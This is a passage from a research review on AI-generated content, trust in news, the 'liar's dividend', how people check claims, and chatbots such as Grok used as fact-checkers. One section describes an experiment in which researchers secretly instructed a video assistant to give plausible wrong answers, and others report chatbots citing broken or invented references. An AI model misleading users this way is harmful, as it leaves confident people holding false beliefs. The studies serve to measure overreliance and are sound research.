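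Results from other studies are mixed. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which people trusted someone less after learning that person had used AI, whether or not they had already suspected it. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and Yang that put AI labels on both AI-generated misinformation and human writing. The labels had no significant effect on perceived accuracy or credibility. Altay and Gilardi, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that people doubted headlines with an AI label partly because they assumed AI had done all the work. The wording of a label may therefore affect how much trust people lose.

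The penalty may also depend on how common AI writing is. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2019), people trusted Airbnb hosts less if a label said the host had used an AI writing assistant, even though humans had written all the profiles. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, such penalties appear in mixed settings, where people believe AI wrote some but not all of the content. If so, distrust of AI writing might be strongest when AI writing is moderately common and weaken once it is normal.

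In six later experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, more than 4,600 participants could not reliably tell whether an unlabeled profile was written by AI or by a person. Readers who distrust whatever sounds like AI will therefore often distrust text that a person wrote.

### The liar's dividend

Law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend." In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched one of four real scandals involving offensive remarks by politicians. Some then read an invented response in which the politician falsely called the story or video fake.

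Schiff and colleagues tested two kinds of response. One appealed to uncertainty, suggesting that so much misinformation makes it hard to know what is true. The other attacked the politician's opponents and called on supporters to rally. Two of the experiments compared text with video. The table gives the rise in support relative to no response, in standard deviations.

| Response and evidence | February 2021 | November 2022 |
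|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, text | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Attack on opponents, text | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Uncertainty, video | Not significant | Not significant |
| Attack on opponents, video | Not significant | 0.14 |

The gains for text are fairly large for a single statement. In the 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal without a response said they would not support the politician. That share fell to between 32% and 34% among people who read either kind of false claim. Across the experiments, attacking opponents raised support in both parties, by 0.28 standard deviations among people from the politician's own party and by 0.17 among people from the opposing party.

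Trust in the media generally did not fall, so the politicians did not gain by making people distrust it. It is less clear whether they gained by making people doubt the scandal. Most of the experiments found no significant change in belief, but the question they asked was ambiguous. A later experiment asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the offensive words. Of those who saw no response, 44% believed the politician had said them, compared with 35% to 36% of those who read a claim that the story was fake.

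Deepfakes may account for little of the benefit politicians get from calling a real story fake. Schiff and colleagues found that claims of misinformation worked better than silence or an apology, and at least as well as a simple denial. Politicians could deny things long before AI could fabricate a speech, so synthetic content adds only the extra support they gain by saying "it's a fake" instead of "I never said it", which could be close to zero. In further work, Schiff and colleagues found that a fact-check can eliminate the politician's gain.

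The video results may no longer hold. Between the 2021 and 2022 experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, and the only successful denial of a video came in 2022. Schiff and colleagues mention growing awareness and strong party feeling just after the 2022 elections as possible reasons. Convincing AI video has become much more common since then, so viewers may now be more willing to believe that a real recording is fake.

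Politicians do use the tactic. In September 2025 a video circulated of someone throwing items out of an upstairs window at the White House. Newsday (2025) reported that President Donald Trump said AI had created it, hours after his press team had seemed to confirm it was real. According to Smith (2025), Trump added, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI." He was openly describing the tactic as useful, but the video was not evidence of serious wrongdoing, and the episode does not show whether the denial convinced anyone.

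*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander who faces a video of an unlawful order in court and falsely says that someone cloned the audio. The claim can help him procedurally even if the judges reject it, presumably because the prosecution has to spend time and money showing that the recording is authentic. In court, then, doubt leads to more checking. Voters have no comparable duty to investigate, and a busy voter may ignore a scandal if someone calls the evidence fake.

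### What a few minutes in a survey can miss

Most of these experiments measured responses straight after a single treatment, so they cannot show whether small effects accumulate over months of exposure or soon fade. Ognyanova, Lazer and colleagues (2020), in *Misinformation in action*, followed Americans for longer, combining repeated surveys with records of their online behaviour. Exposure to fake news was linked to lower trust in mainstream media across party lines. But among moderates and conservatives, it also predicted more confidence in political institutions, at a time when Republicans held power. Most of the fake news these people read leaned to the right, and its political message may have affected them more than the fact that it was false. The study also did not randomise what they read.

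The choice of headlines can also affect the results. Researchers often use false stories that fact-checkers have already examined, which may be easier to recognise than new ones. *A New Approach to Measuring Belief in Misinfo* describes studies that showed Americans popular false stories within 48 hours of publication. Participants rated the stories as true 33.2% of the time, which the paper calls substantially more than in earlier studies. People may therefore be somewhat more likely to believe new fakes than the tendency towards disbelief suggests.

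A list of headlines also lacks much of what people use in a real feed, such as familiar accounts, replies and the ability to scroll past or block a source. Researchers can run experiments in real feeds instead. In March 2024 one team studied 3,395 WhatsApp or Instagram users in France and Germany and increased the amount of reliable news that some of them saw. UC Davis' *Does Following News on Social Media Help People Tell Fact from Fiction?* reports that this can make users more resilient to misinformation. Because the study added reliable news, it does not show what extra fakes would do. A similar experiment could test the effect of more synthetic content without deceiving anyone if the added posts were true.

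These studies measured belief and trust but not checking, which is their most important gap. A skeptic who wants to look up a headline and a cynic who has already dismissed it may both rate it 2 out of 5. Tulin and colleagues cite research linking skepticism to checking, such as reading fact-checks, when people doubt because they want to be accurate.

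## What people do after meeting fakes: reading, searching and checking

Distrust would matter much less if people kept reading and checking as before. A newspaper's records can at least show whether they keep reading. Campante and colleagues used records from the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large and respected German daily, to study how its readers behaved after learning how hard AI images are to recognise.

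### A quiz that nearly everyone failed

In late February and early March 2025, the newspaper invited its subscribers by email, and 1% of its website's visitors by pop-up, to take a quiz. A random half of the 17,199 people who took it looked at three pairs of pictures and tried to say which ones AI had made. The other half looked at similar pairs of real photographs and named the countries they came from. Both quizzes took about four minutes, so any later difference between the groups should come from encountering AI images rather than from taking a quiz.

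People who took the AI quiz answered 28% of the questions correctly, compared with 88% in the other group. Each question had four possible answers (left, right, both or neither), so someone guessing would have scored 25% on average. More than a third got every question wrong, and only about 2% got all three right. People who took the AI quiz also knew they were struggling, since they rated its difficulty at 4.7 out of 6, against 1.5 for the other quiz. If people give up when they find they can't tell real from fake, these readers should have begun to give up.

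Readers' concern about disinformation rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, or 0.22 points from an average of about 5.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Trust in all six outlets and platforms in the survey, from the public broadcasters to TikTok, fell slightly. A 2025 working paper by Campante and colleagues reported a fall of 0.1 standard deviations, but their slides from July 2026 reported 0.05. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* started at 2.91 out of 3 and fell by about 0.02 points, equivalent to one reader in fifty lowering their rating by one point.

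Yet these readers used the newspaper more. Campante and colleagues matched about 6,000 quiz-takers to records of their visits and subscriptions. Over the next three days, people who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often than the comparison group. After five months, the share still subscribing was about 1.1 percentage points higher than in the comparison group, so roughly a third fewer had left.

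Both effects are small in absolute terms. The extra visits come to about one page for every three readers over the three days. The difference in subscriptions is about 35 people out of the roughly 3,000 who took the AI quiz. The true effect on subscriptions could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. Still, a survey alone would have been misleading, because it would have shown more worry, less trust and no change in what readers said they would pay.

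### Who came back, and for how long

About 94% of the participants were subscribers, and almost all of them gave the newspaper the highest possible trust rating, so they had a source they trusted to turn to when they became worried. The experiment can't show how people react if they trust no outlet or can't afford the one they trust.

Most of the additional visits came from heavy readers, who normally visited 11.5 pages a day and added about a quarter of a page. Light readers, who averaged one visit every three days, showed no measurable increase, although their concern had risen just as much. But the margin of error for light readers was about a fifth of their usual visits, so a rise of 2.5% would have been too small to detect. They may therefore have responded as much as heavy readers in proportion to their usual visits. *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025), the experiment's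 registration, included this comparison but described its likely direction as ambiguous.

The registered plan was also to compare readers by their quiz scores, but the slides compare them by how hard they found the quiz, which was closely related to their scores. Among readers who found their quiz hard, the AI version raised daily visits by 0.12 and retention by 1.6 percentage points. Among the rest, the estimates were 0.02 and 0.7 percentage points, neither clearly different from zero. Under the strong claim, the people who struggle most should instead withdraw most. However, the experiment did not randomise how hard people found the quiz, and those who admit to finding it hard may differ in other ways, such as being more careful.

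The rise in visits also faded, from 0.085 visits a day in the first five days to 0.063 in the next five and 0.033 by the third week. Only the first of these increases was statistically significant. The gap in subscriptions, however, grew from 0.4 percentage points after two months to 1.2 after five. Perhaps people still remember the worry when they consider cancelling, even after it stops affecting their daily habits, but the experiment did not test this.

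A second survey in February 2026, with a different sample of 1,683 people, found no effect on concern (−0.017 standard deviations) or on trust. The estimate for concern is precise enough to rule out an effect close to the original 0.3. Readers may have become used to AI images by then, or the effect may not last. Because the samples differ, the second survey cannot show which explanation is correct.

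The treatment was a single short warning, which is its biggest difference from saturation. Someone who meets fakes every day might turn to a trusted newspaper each time, stop noticing, or grow tired of the subject. The quiz also didn't change the newspaper's own content, so its readers still had a source they could turn to, which they might not have in a real flood.

The extra visits may not have been checks. Readers did not open more articles about AI or sport, and the extra traffic did not come through links on social media. To tell checks from ordinary reading, researchers would need to know what each reader had seen just before the visit.

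### When the doubtful picture is the outlet's own

Readers might be less loyal to their newspaper if they suspected it of using AI images. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 British adults the same real article on protests in California, published by The Conversation, a news site led by academics. Some participants saw the original agency photograph, and others saw a close copy made by the image generator DALL·E. Each picture appeared with or without a line stating its source. Participants could then sign up for the site's weekly newsletter.

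The picture made little difference to sign-up rates, which ranged from 36.5% to 39.3% across the four groups. With roughly 700 people per group, the experiment could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but it would have detected a collapse in sign-ups.

Participants could not tell the real photograph from the AI image. Among those who saw the photograph without a credit, 47% said AI had made it, and 46% said the same of the unlabelled AI image. Crediting the photographer lowered the share who thought the real picture was fake only slightly, to 43%.

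Newsletter sign-ups were about 10 percentage points lower among people who believed the picture was AI-made, even if it was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that this belief reduces demand, but the experiment can't establish this because it randomised the picture, not the belief. People were also asked about the picture after the newsletter offer, so some may have declined the newsletter because they disliked the site, and then assumed its picture was AI-made.

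If the belief does reduce demand, the German result is less reassuring for news outlets. Fakes elsewhere may lead people to a trusted newspaper, as Campante and colleagues' model predicts, but only while readers think the newspaper's own pictures are real. Almost half of the British participants doubted a genuine agency photograph on a reputable site. An outlet could therefore lose readers because of fakes published elsewhere.

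Rasul, Calabrese and colleagues (2025), in *It's All Fake News!*, found signs of a more general withdrawal, but only in what people said they would do. In December 2024, 637 Americans read a short story set in the fictional city of Greenfield. In most versions, traditional or social media covered a health crisis and made honest mistakes, lied, or got the facts right. A comparison group read about Greenfield's harvest festival. Participants then rated how often they intended to get news from various sources in the coming week, from 1 (never) to 7 (six or seven days).

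| Story about traditional media | Intended use of traditional news | Intended use of AI for news |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistakes | 3.05 | 2.65 |
| Lies | 3.14 | 2.75 |
| Accurate reporting | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Harvest festival | 3.18 | 3.11 |

People who read about mistakes or lies planned to use traditional news significantly less than people who read about accurate reporting, but did not differ significantly from those who read a story about a harvest. The averages suggest that much of the gap arose because the story about good journalism made news more attractive, rather than because stories about bad journalism put people off. Stories about mistakes on social media reduced intended use of social media for news compared with the harvest story (2.59 versus 2.75).

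Rasul and colleagues also suggest that cynicism is contagious, since people who read about failures in traditional media were less inclined to get news from AI. But the figure in the last column is lowest for people who had read that traditional media got the facts right, which cynicism can't explain. Any story about journalists covering a health crisis may have made a chatbot seem like a poor substitute.

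For *Misinformation in action*, Ognyanova and colleagues tracked the web browsing of 227 Americans for about a month around the 2018 midterm elections. Visiting at least one known fake news site predicted 5% lower trust in the media, after adjusting for each person's initial trust. Reading legitimate right-leaning news did not predict a fall in trust, so the political slant of the fake news probably doesn't fully explain the link. However, people who were already losing trust in the press may have sought alternatives, and the 227 were only the 8% of survey participants who agreed to be tracked. The researchers used the browsing histories to measure who had encountered fake news, not whether anyone looked up what they had read.

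### Searches that make false stories more believable

Checking only helps if it usually gives the right answer. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this in five experiments with Americans, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. Participants judged popular articles from mainstream and unreliable outlets, usually within two or three days of publication. The researchers encouraged some participants to search online before judging, and required it in the fifth experiment. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles at the same time, and their most common verdict counted as the right answer.

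Searching made people more likely to believe false and misleading articles in all five experiments. It usually made them more likely to believe true ones too. The last column below, calculated from the other two, shows the share of articles that would have to be true for searching to add as many true beliefs as false ones.

| Experiment | Rise in false articles rated true (points) | Rise in true articles rated true (points) | Break-even share of true articles |
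|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles, searchers against non-searchers | 5.7 | 7.2 | 44% |
| 2. New articles, same people before and after searching | 7.1 | 2.1 (not significant) | 77% |
| 3. As 2, but three to six months after publication | 6.6 | 4.7 | 58% |
| 4. As 2, but only articles about COVID-19 | 6.7 | 3.0 (not significant) | 69% |
| 5. As 1, with a record of each search | 10.7 | 15.0 | 42% |

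Searching online to check articles can help in a mostly true feed and do harm in a mostly false one, even if the person searches in the same way. By the first experiment's figures, if someone checks 100 articles this way and 90 are true, searching leads them to accept about six more true articles and less than one more false one. If only 20 are true, they accept between one and two more true articles and between four and five more false ones.

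Most people see far more true news than false news online, so someone who searched for every story would probably benefit. But people are more likely to look up stories that seem suspicious, and these are more often false. A flood of fakes could push the share of true stories below the break-even point even if people searched as often and as well as before. It might also raise the break-even point by filling search results with more copies of the same falsehood.

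In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly judged an article false or misleading rated it true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly judged it true switched to false or misleading. The effect of searching was nearly the same in the third experiment, which used the same articles months later, when fact-checkers had had time to respond.

Aslett and colleagues attribute the problem to "data voids", topics on which a search engine has little reliable material to return. Unreliable outlets often copy one another and use phrases that other outlets avoid. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the first ten Google results participants saw. At least one unreliable news site appeared for 38% of people searching about false articles, compared with 15% of those searching about true ones.

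Search results depended heavily on the words people used. One false article warned of an "engineered famine" that lockdowns and vaccine mandates would cause. Of the searches that included both "engineered" and "famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did. About 9% of all searches repeated an article's headline or web address, and 77% of those returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to search for the headline or address.

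People who saw unreliable results became more likely to believe the false article. Those who saw only very reliable sites became neither more nor less likely to believe it than if they had not searched. A reliable newspaper's article about food prices does not mention a false report of famine published elsewhere, and fact-checkers never get to most false stories. The comparison between these groups is weaker evidence than the main result, because the search terms people chose affected which results they saw.

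These failures would not teach people that checking is futile, because people learn helplessness from failures they notice. Someone who finds three sites repeating a false story thinks the search worked, as did the Russians who looked for confirmation of state news. Bad search results therefore explain false beliefs better than they explain apathy, unless people later find out they were wrong and blame the search.

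### Whether better searching would help

Aslett and colleagues reworded the search instructions in an additional experiment and found similar results, so the effect on false articles does not depend on one particular wording. The experiments in *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news*, from the same research centre at New York University, had results in the same direction. There is less evidence from other groups, and it is more mixed.

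Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, reanalysed the fifth experiment's records of 765 searches about misleading articles. People who ended up believing the article made 46% of the searches. Those who correctly rejected it searched slightly more often (1.8 times on average, against 1.5) and saw results from slightly more reliable sites. They also used fewer words from the headline in their queries, and fewer still in later searches.

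Elsweiler and colleagues conclude that how people search matters more than whether they search. But they compared only people who searched, and the result may partly reflect the doubts that people started with. Someone who already suspects a story is more likely to type "famine hoax" than to paste in the headline, and is also more likely to reject the story whatever the results say. They also tried to teach better searching through the design of the search page, with limited success. Reading the full list of results did seem to help participants choose better words for their next search.

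*Online search is more likely to lead students to validate true news* (2023) found the opposite imbalance to Aslett and colleagues' before-and-after experiments. Searching mostly helped students recognise true stories they had first doubted. The share who correctly judged false stories to be false fell from 96% to 80% after searching, although the paper's test of the change in ratings of false stories was far from significant (p = 0.79). With 96% right at the start, there was almost no room for searching to help.

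One smaller study found that searching made people trust misleading videos less, as media literacy teachers hope it will. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of such videos before and after searching online. Their average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9, and they also rated the speakers as less credible. The videos may have been easier to check than the articles in Aslett and colleagues' study if reliable sites had already discussed them. That would fit the idea of data voids, that the danger comes from claims too new or obscure for anyone to have answered. Synthetic content can introduce such claims faster than fact-checkers can answer them.

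### What people say they do, and what records show

Aslett and colleagues cite research in which a majority of internet users said they check facts online at least once a day. Even if that is true, we can infer little from it about the share of claims they check.

Other surveys measure doubt rather than checking. In October 2025, the research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,539 American consumers. It found that 61% frequently questioned whether the information behind their everyday decisions was reliable, and 68% frequently wondered whether what they saw was real. These people still care about the truth. But a person can wonder whether a video is real and scroll on, so the figures don't show how much people check.

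The Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* gives more detail on the 2025 survey's question about where people would go to check a suspicious claim. The question does not measure how often people check. The institute warns that many people probably overestimate how often and how thoroughly they do so, because they feel they ought to check.

The answer most relevant to the strong claim may be "don't know", which 13% of respondents gave. It was more than twice as common (29%) among people who could not place themselves on the political left or right, who are often disengaged from politics. People with little formal education were also less likely to name any of the main places to check, including news outlets, official sources and search engines. Not knowing where to look is closer to helplessness than low trust is. But it could also be a long-standing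 result of limited education and political disengagement, and a single year's survey can't show whether synthetic content has made it more common.

Trust seems to affect where people would check claims. In Denmark, Finland and Sweden, where trust in news is fairly high, about half of respondents said they would turn to news outlets. Fewer said so in France, Italy and Spain, where trust is lower. If synthetic content reduces trust in news, some people may lose a place to check claims while they still want to check them. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s readers still had a place to check, but their trust had barely fallen.

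Records of behaviour allow only a rough comparison with these claims. Many people say they would consult a fact-checking site, yet such sites normally have very small audiences. Both can be true if people visit these sites only in rare moments of serious doubt, but not if many people use them every day. None of the other records shows how many claims people look up unprompted. The German newspaper's records count visits, those from 2018 count encounters with fake news sites, and those in Aslett and colleagues' fifth experiment cover searches that participants had to make.

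None of these studies followed people's checking over time as synthetic content grew. Campante and colleagues tracked subscriptions rather than checking, for up to 11 months, and they began in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. Researchers would need to know how much people checked before synthetic content spread to test whether they are now giving up on it.

Old browsing records might supply a baseline. Ognyanova and colleagues tracked participants' normal browsing in 2018, so researchers could count how often a visit to a doubtful site led to a search about the same story, then repeat the count with a new group. They would have to match the two groups closely, because people who agree to tracking are unusual and may have become more so. They would also have to record conversations with chatbots, which younger people are especially likely to name as a way to check. Otherwise,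 someone who had switched from Google to ChatGPT would be counted as having stopped checking.

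## Asking a chatbot whether something is true

Someone who asks a chatbot about a doubtful claim is still checking it, but leaves much of the searching and judging to the chatbot. With a search engine, the person has to open some of the listed pages and decide which to believe, whereas a chatbot gives a verdict. People could therefore check more claims than before while examining less evidence themselves.

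### How many people ask

The best records come from X, formerly Twitter, where users can reply to a post and ask X's chatbot, Grok, whether it is true. "Is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in the six months after X integrated it, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted the English-language fact-check requests that users sent to Grok or to Perplexity, an AI search tool that also answers on X. They found 1.67 million between February and September 2025. A later version of the paper puts the number at 1.56 million, or about 6,400 a day.

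Nobody told these users to check anything, unlike the participants in most search experiments. Their requests are the closest thing to a record of unprompted checking, but they don't show that checking has increased, because some of these users might otherwise have searched Google, which would not have been publicly visible.

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied a random tenth of the requests to Grok that used phrases such as "is this true" in January and February 2026. The sample contained 47,899 requests, which implies a total of about 8,000 a day. A language model classified 24% of the sample as rhetorical or as containing no question. Grok gave a verdict of true or false on 19,042 of the posts it was asked about, and rated 51.4% of those true.

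If Grok's verdicts are right, these users therefore doubted accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones. Whether that reflects poor judgement depends on how much of X is accurate. If nine in ten posts are true, users who check a set that is half false are choosing quite well, but if only half are true, they are doing no better than chance.

Outside X, the evidence comes mostly from surveys. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. The share is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. About a third of all these weekly users ask a chatbot how reliable a news source is, or roughly 3% of everyone surveyed.

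That use is relatively popular in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. Some people who doubt their country's media are evidently still trying to find out what to believe. But chatbot users tend to follow the news closely, so the survey provides little evidence about the people most likely to have given up trying.

### Sources that few people open

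Many AI answers include links that people can use to check them. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested how AI summaries affect the use of links. They recruited over 1,000 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. The extension hid Google's AI summaries in search results for a randomly chosen group.

Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who could see the summary clicked an average of 0.38 ordinary results, compared with 0.61 when the extension hid it, a fall of 38%. The researchers later updated that figure to 39.8% in ProMarket. The summaries did not change how many searches people made or how satisfied they were with the results.

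Most searches are not attempts to check a claim, and someone looking up a boiling point has little reason to open a page. Still, people did not search more often over two weeks, as they might have if easier answers had made them more curious about what is true.

People rarely open the sources that a summary cites. Pew Research Center recorded 68,879 searches by 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that users clicked a cited source about 1% of the time, according to Particle.news' *Google AI Overviews Halve Clicks as Google and Pew Disagree on Impact*. Google disputes the study's method and says the searches were unrepresentative.

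People report clicking much more often than that. In the Reuters Institute survey, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, but only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* puts the share among those users at 42%. Of the chatbot users who click through, 44% say they do it to verify the news, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

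The survey and the browsing records measure different things. Someone who opens a source for one answer in twenty might call that "often", and Pew's figure includes searches where nothing was in doubt. The institute also warns that people may misreport how often they click.

Even people who are trying to judge an answer may not open its sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students clicked at most about 12% of any chatbot's references, yet mostly rated their satisfaction with the answers above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to establish how often people open sources, but unlike ordinary users, these students had been asked to evaluate the answers.

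Grok's answers on X often give users no source to open. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of the answers gave a link or named a source, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest offered no evidence.

### Wrong citations raise trust as much as right ones

Even bad links can make an answer more convincing. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment with 4,927 people chosen to represent American adults. Participants read answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, then rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was.

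Participants all read the same text, taken from Google's AI summaries, but its presentation varied. They trusted it somewhat less when they thought AI had produced it than when it looked like an ordinary search result, although this difference did not hold up in one of the paper's robustness checks. Adding references to the AI version raised trust in it, and broken or invented references raised trust about as much as valid ones.

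Participants who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers than those who saw none, but they found bad references no less reassuring than good ones. The experiment shows that people give an answer credit for having references without finding out whether the references support it. It doesn't show that references make people believe false answers, because the text of the answers stayed the same.

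*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* similarly reports that even randomly chosen citations raised trust. Trust was lower when participants checked the citations. Perhaps they noticed that the citations were irrelevant, or perhaps people who already distrusted an answer were more likely to check them.

Opening every source an AI search engine cites would often take longer than a web search. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that four AI search engines cited an average of 7 to 15 sources per answer. The number of citations is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate of the chatbots tested but answered 93.7% of news questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the second-highest citation rate and answered 85.0% correctly.

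### How often the verdicts are wrong

In those results, GPT-5 got about one news question in seven wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro about one in sixteen. Newer models may do better. But questions with a known answer are easier to score than the posts people argue about on X, where even professionals often disagree.

The later version of Renault, Mosleh and Rand's paper compares Grok's verdicts on 188 posts with those of three professional fact-checkers. Wack and Warren report that Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Since the fact-checkers disagreed among themselves almost as often, Grok was not necessarily wrong in the other 42% of cases. An earlier comparison of 100 posts was less favourable to Grok, with 54.5% agreement compared with 64.0% among the fact-checkers.

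Verdicts of this quality can still help. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, *@Grok Is This True?* found that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But when participants knew a fact-check came from Grok, their responses divided along party lines, which did not happen with Perplexity. People evidently judge a chatbot partly by whose side they think it is on, as many Russians judge their news outlets.

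### When a reliable assistant starts to mislead

An occasional error does little damage if people notice it. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*. In their experiment, 917 people in the United States and Britain each answered nine questions about short news or history videos, for a total of 8,253 tasks. The questions came in three rounds of three, on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible.

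One group had only the videos. A second group also had an AI assistant that could process the videos and answer questions about them. A third group had the same assistant for two rounds, but in the last round the researchers secretly instructed it to give plausible wrong answers. The table shows approximate accuracy for the longer videos (one to five minutes).

| Help available | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
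|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 86% | 50% |
| Videos and a reliable assistant | 93% | 85% |
| Videos and a misleading assistant | 81% | About 20% |

The reliable assistant helped most when people skipped the relevant part of the video. It also cut the time people took by about 10% with short videos and 25% with long ones. But when the assistant became misleading, people who had not watched the relevant part did much worse than they would have without it. These people gave about 60% of the answers on long videos in that round, so overall accuracy was only around 44%.

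Participants did not seem to realise how much worse they were doing. Their confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 whether they had no assistant, a reliable one or a misleading one. This is the opposite of helplessness, because they felt sure of wrong answers.

A minority did become suspicious. With short videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part for 7.9% of answers when the assistant was reliable and 15.7% when it was misleading. With long videos, the figures were 9.9% and 13.8%. People in the short-video group also saved no time with the misleading assistant, perhaps because some stopped to verify what it told them.

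The experiment probably exaggerates how trusting people are when an answer matters to them. The assistant had been reliable for two rounds, and a mistake about the Olympics had no consequences for participants, who had reason to finish quickly. The simple theory of checking predicts that people will trust a source under those conditions. Participants also chose whether to watch the video, so those who skipped it may have been less careful to begin with.

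Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, found that people relied too much on AI search when it gave incorrect information. In a second experiment, colour-coded highlighting helped people detect the errors and make more accurate decisions. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), participants who saw web search results alongside AI answers rated invented content as less accurate than participants who saw no search results did.

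Such warnings can also cause needless doubt. Li and Aral found that highlighting where the AI was less certain lowered trust, even when the highlighting also showed where it was more certain. A warning is useful only if it makes people doubt the false parts of an answer more than the true ones.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

People might also lose the ability to judge news for themselves if a chatbot always does it for them. The most direct test so far is a month-long experiment at the MIT Media Lab, reported in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025). The experiment received wide attention only after a university news release in June 2026.

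The researchers recruited 105 people online. After 28 had dropped out and the researchers had excluded 10 for failing attention checks, 67 remained. Each took part in sessions at the start of the study, after two weeks and after four weeks. Every session had the same steps:

1. Participants judged four headlines with pictures, two real and two fake, without help.
2. They discussed the same four items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, then judged them again.
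3. They judged at least four new items without help.

The chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points between the first and second steps. The test favored the chatbot, because the researchers had removed the six items it misclassified and had designed it to persuade participants of the correct answer. A chatbot that is sometimes wrong would presumably help less, and could talk people out of correct answers.

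The alarming result is a fall of 15.3 points in unaided accuracy between the third step in week zero and the third step in week four. Both tests came immediately after people had used the chatbot. MIT News' *Consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* incorrectly describes the comparison as being with performance before the study started.

The first step is a better test of lasting harm, because participants had not used the study's chatbot for two weeks. Accuracy on this step fell by 6.8 points between week zero and week four, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the chatbot may have damaged people's judgement or had no lasting effect. The result does suggest that participants learned little, since four weeks of coaching should have raised their scores.

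The experiment also had no comparison group that did the same tasks without a chatbot. Participants could have become bored or tired, or the later items could have been harder. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that a group without AI would help separate these explanations. They also suggest fatigue may have contributed to the fall in the third step.

Nearly all of that fall came from fake items, which participants increasingly accepted as real. They recognised real news about as well as before. In signal detection terms, their discernment fell and their response bias moved towards "true". If the chatbot caused this, it made people too trusting, whereas the strong claim about synthetic content predicts they will trust too little.

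About a quarter of participants came to feel that the chatbot was teaching them to spot fakes, though the group's scores did not improve. One participant said that the chatbot had checked the stories for them, "so I was fairly passive in this process". But the paper uses this person's comments to illustrate both growing skepticism and growing dependence, so its classification of participants is not very reliable.

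How the chatbot talked to people may matter. Participants whose conversations included guiding questions did somewhat better on fake items afterwards, though worse while the chatbot was helping. The researchers examined 21 conversational strategies, so this link could easily be due to chance. The study measured how well people judged a headline and picture, not whether they would look for more evidence at home.

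### Easier checking or one more trusted source

Chatbots could keep people checking by reducing the effort it takes, which Grey and Segerie feared would be more than most people are willing to make. On X, Grok typically replies within a minute. Community Notes, in which volunteers add corrections to posts, are much slower. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 3.3% of posts had a displayed note, and those notes typically appeared more than seven hours after someone had first asked Grok.

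The volume of requests to Grok suggests that at least some people check claims when checking is quick, and have not concluded that it is futile. Mayerhofer and colleagues found that people switch between chatbots and search engines, often using one to verify the other, according to ldblog's *Just Checking*, a review of recent research. This check helps less if both draw on the same pages.

A less hopeful reading is that people are trusting a chatbot instead of checking for themselves. They click on fewer sources when Google gives them a summary, and they watched less of the videos when they had an assistant. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou in which volunteers wrote and rated fewer Community Notes after Grok's launch than expected from earlier trends. Other people may see fewer corrections as a result, because a displayed note reaches everyone who sees a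 post, while Grok's replies often reach only a small audience.

Relying on a chatbot can still be sensible. The driver with the flood clip saves ten minutes by taking a detour if the flood is real, and she can find out whether it is with a two-minute call to a friend. Suppose she thinks the clip is equally likely to be real or fake, and that asking a chatbot takes no time but gives the wrong answer 15% of the time, whether the clip is real or fake. The table shows how many minutes she gains on average.

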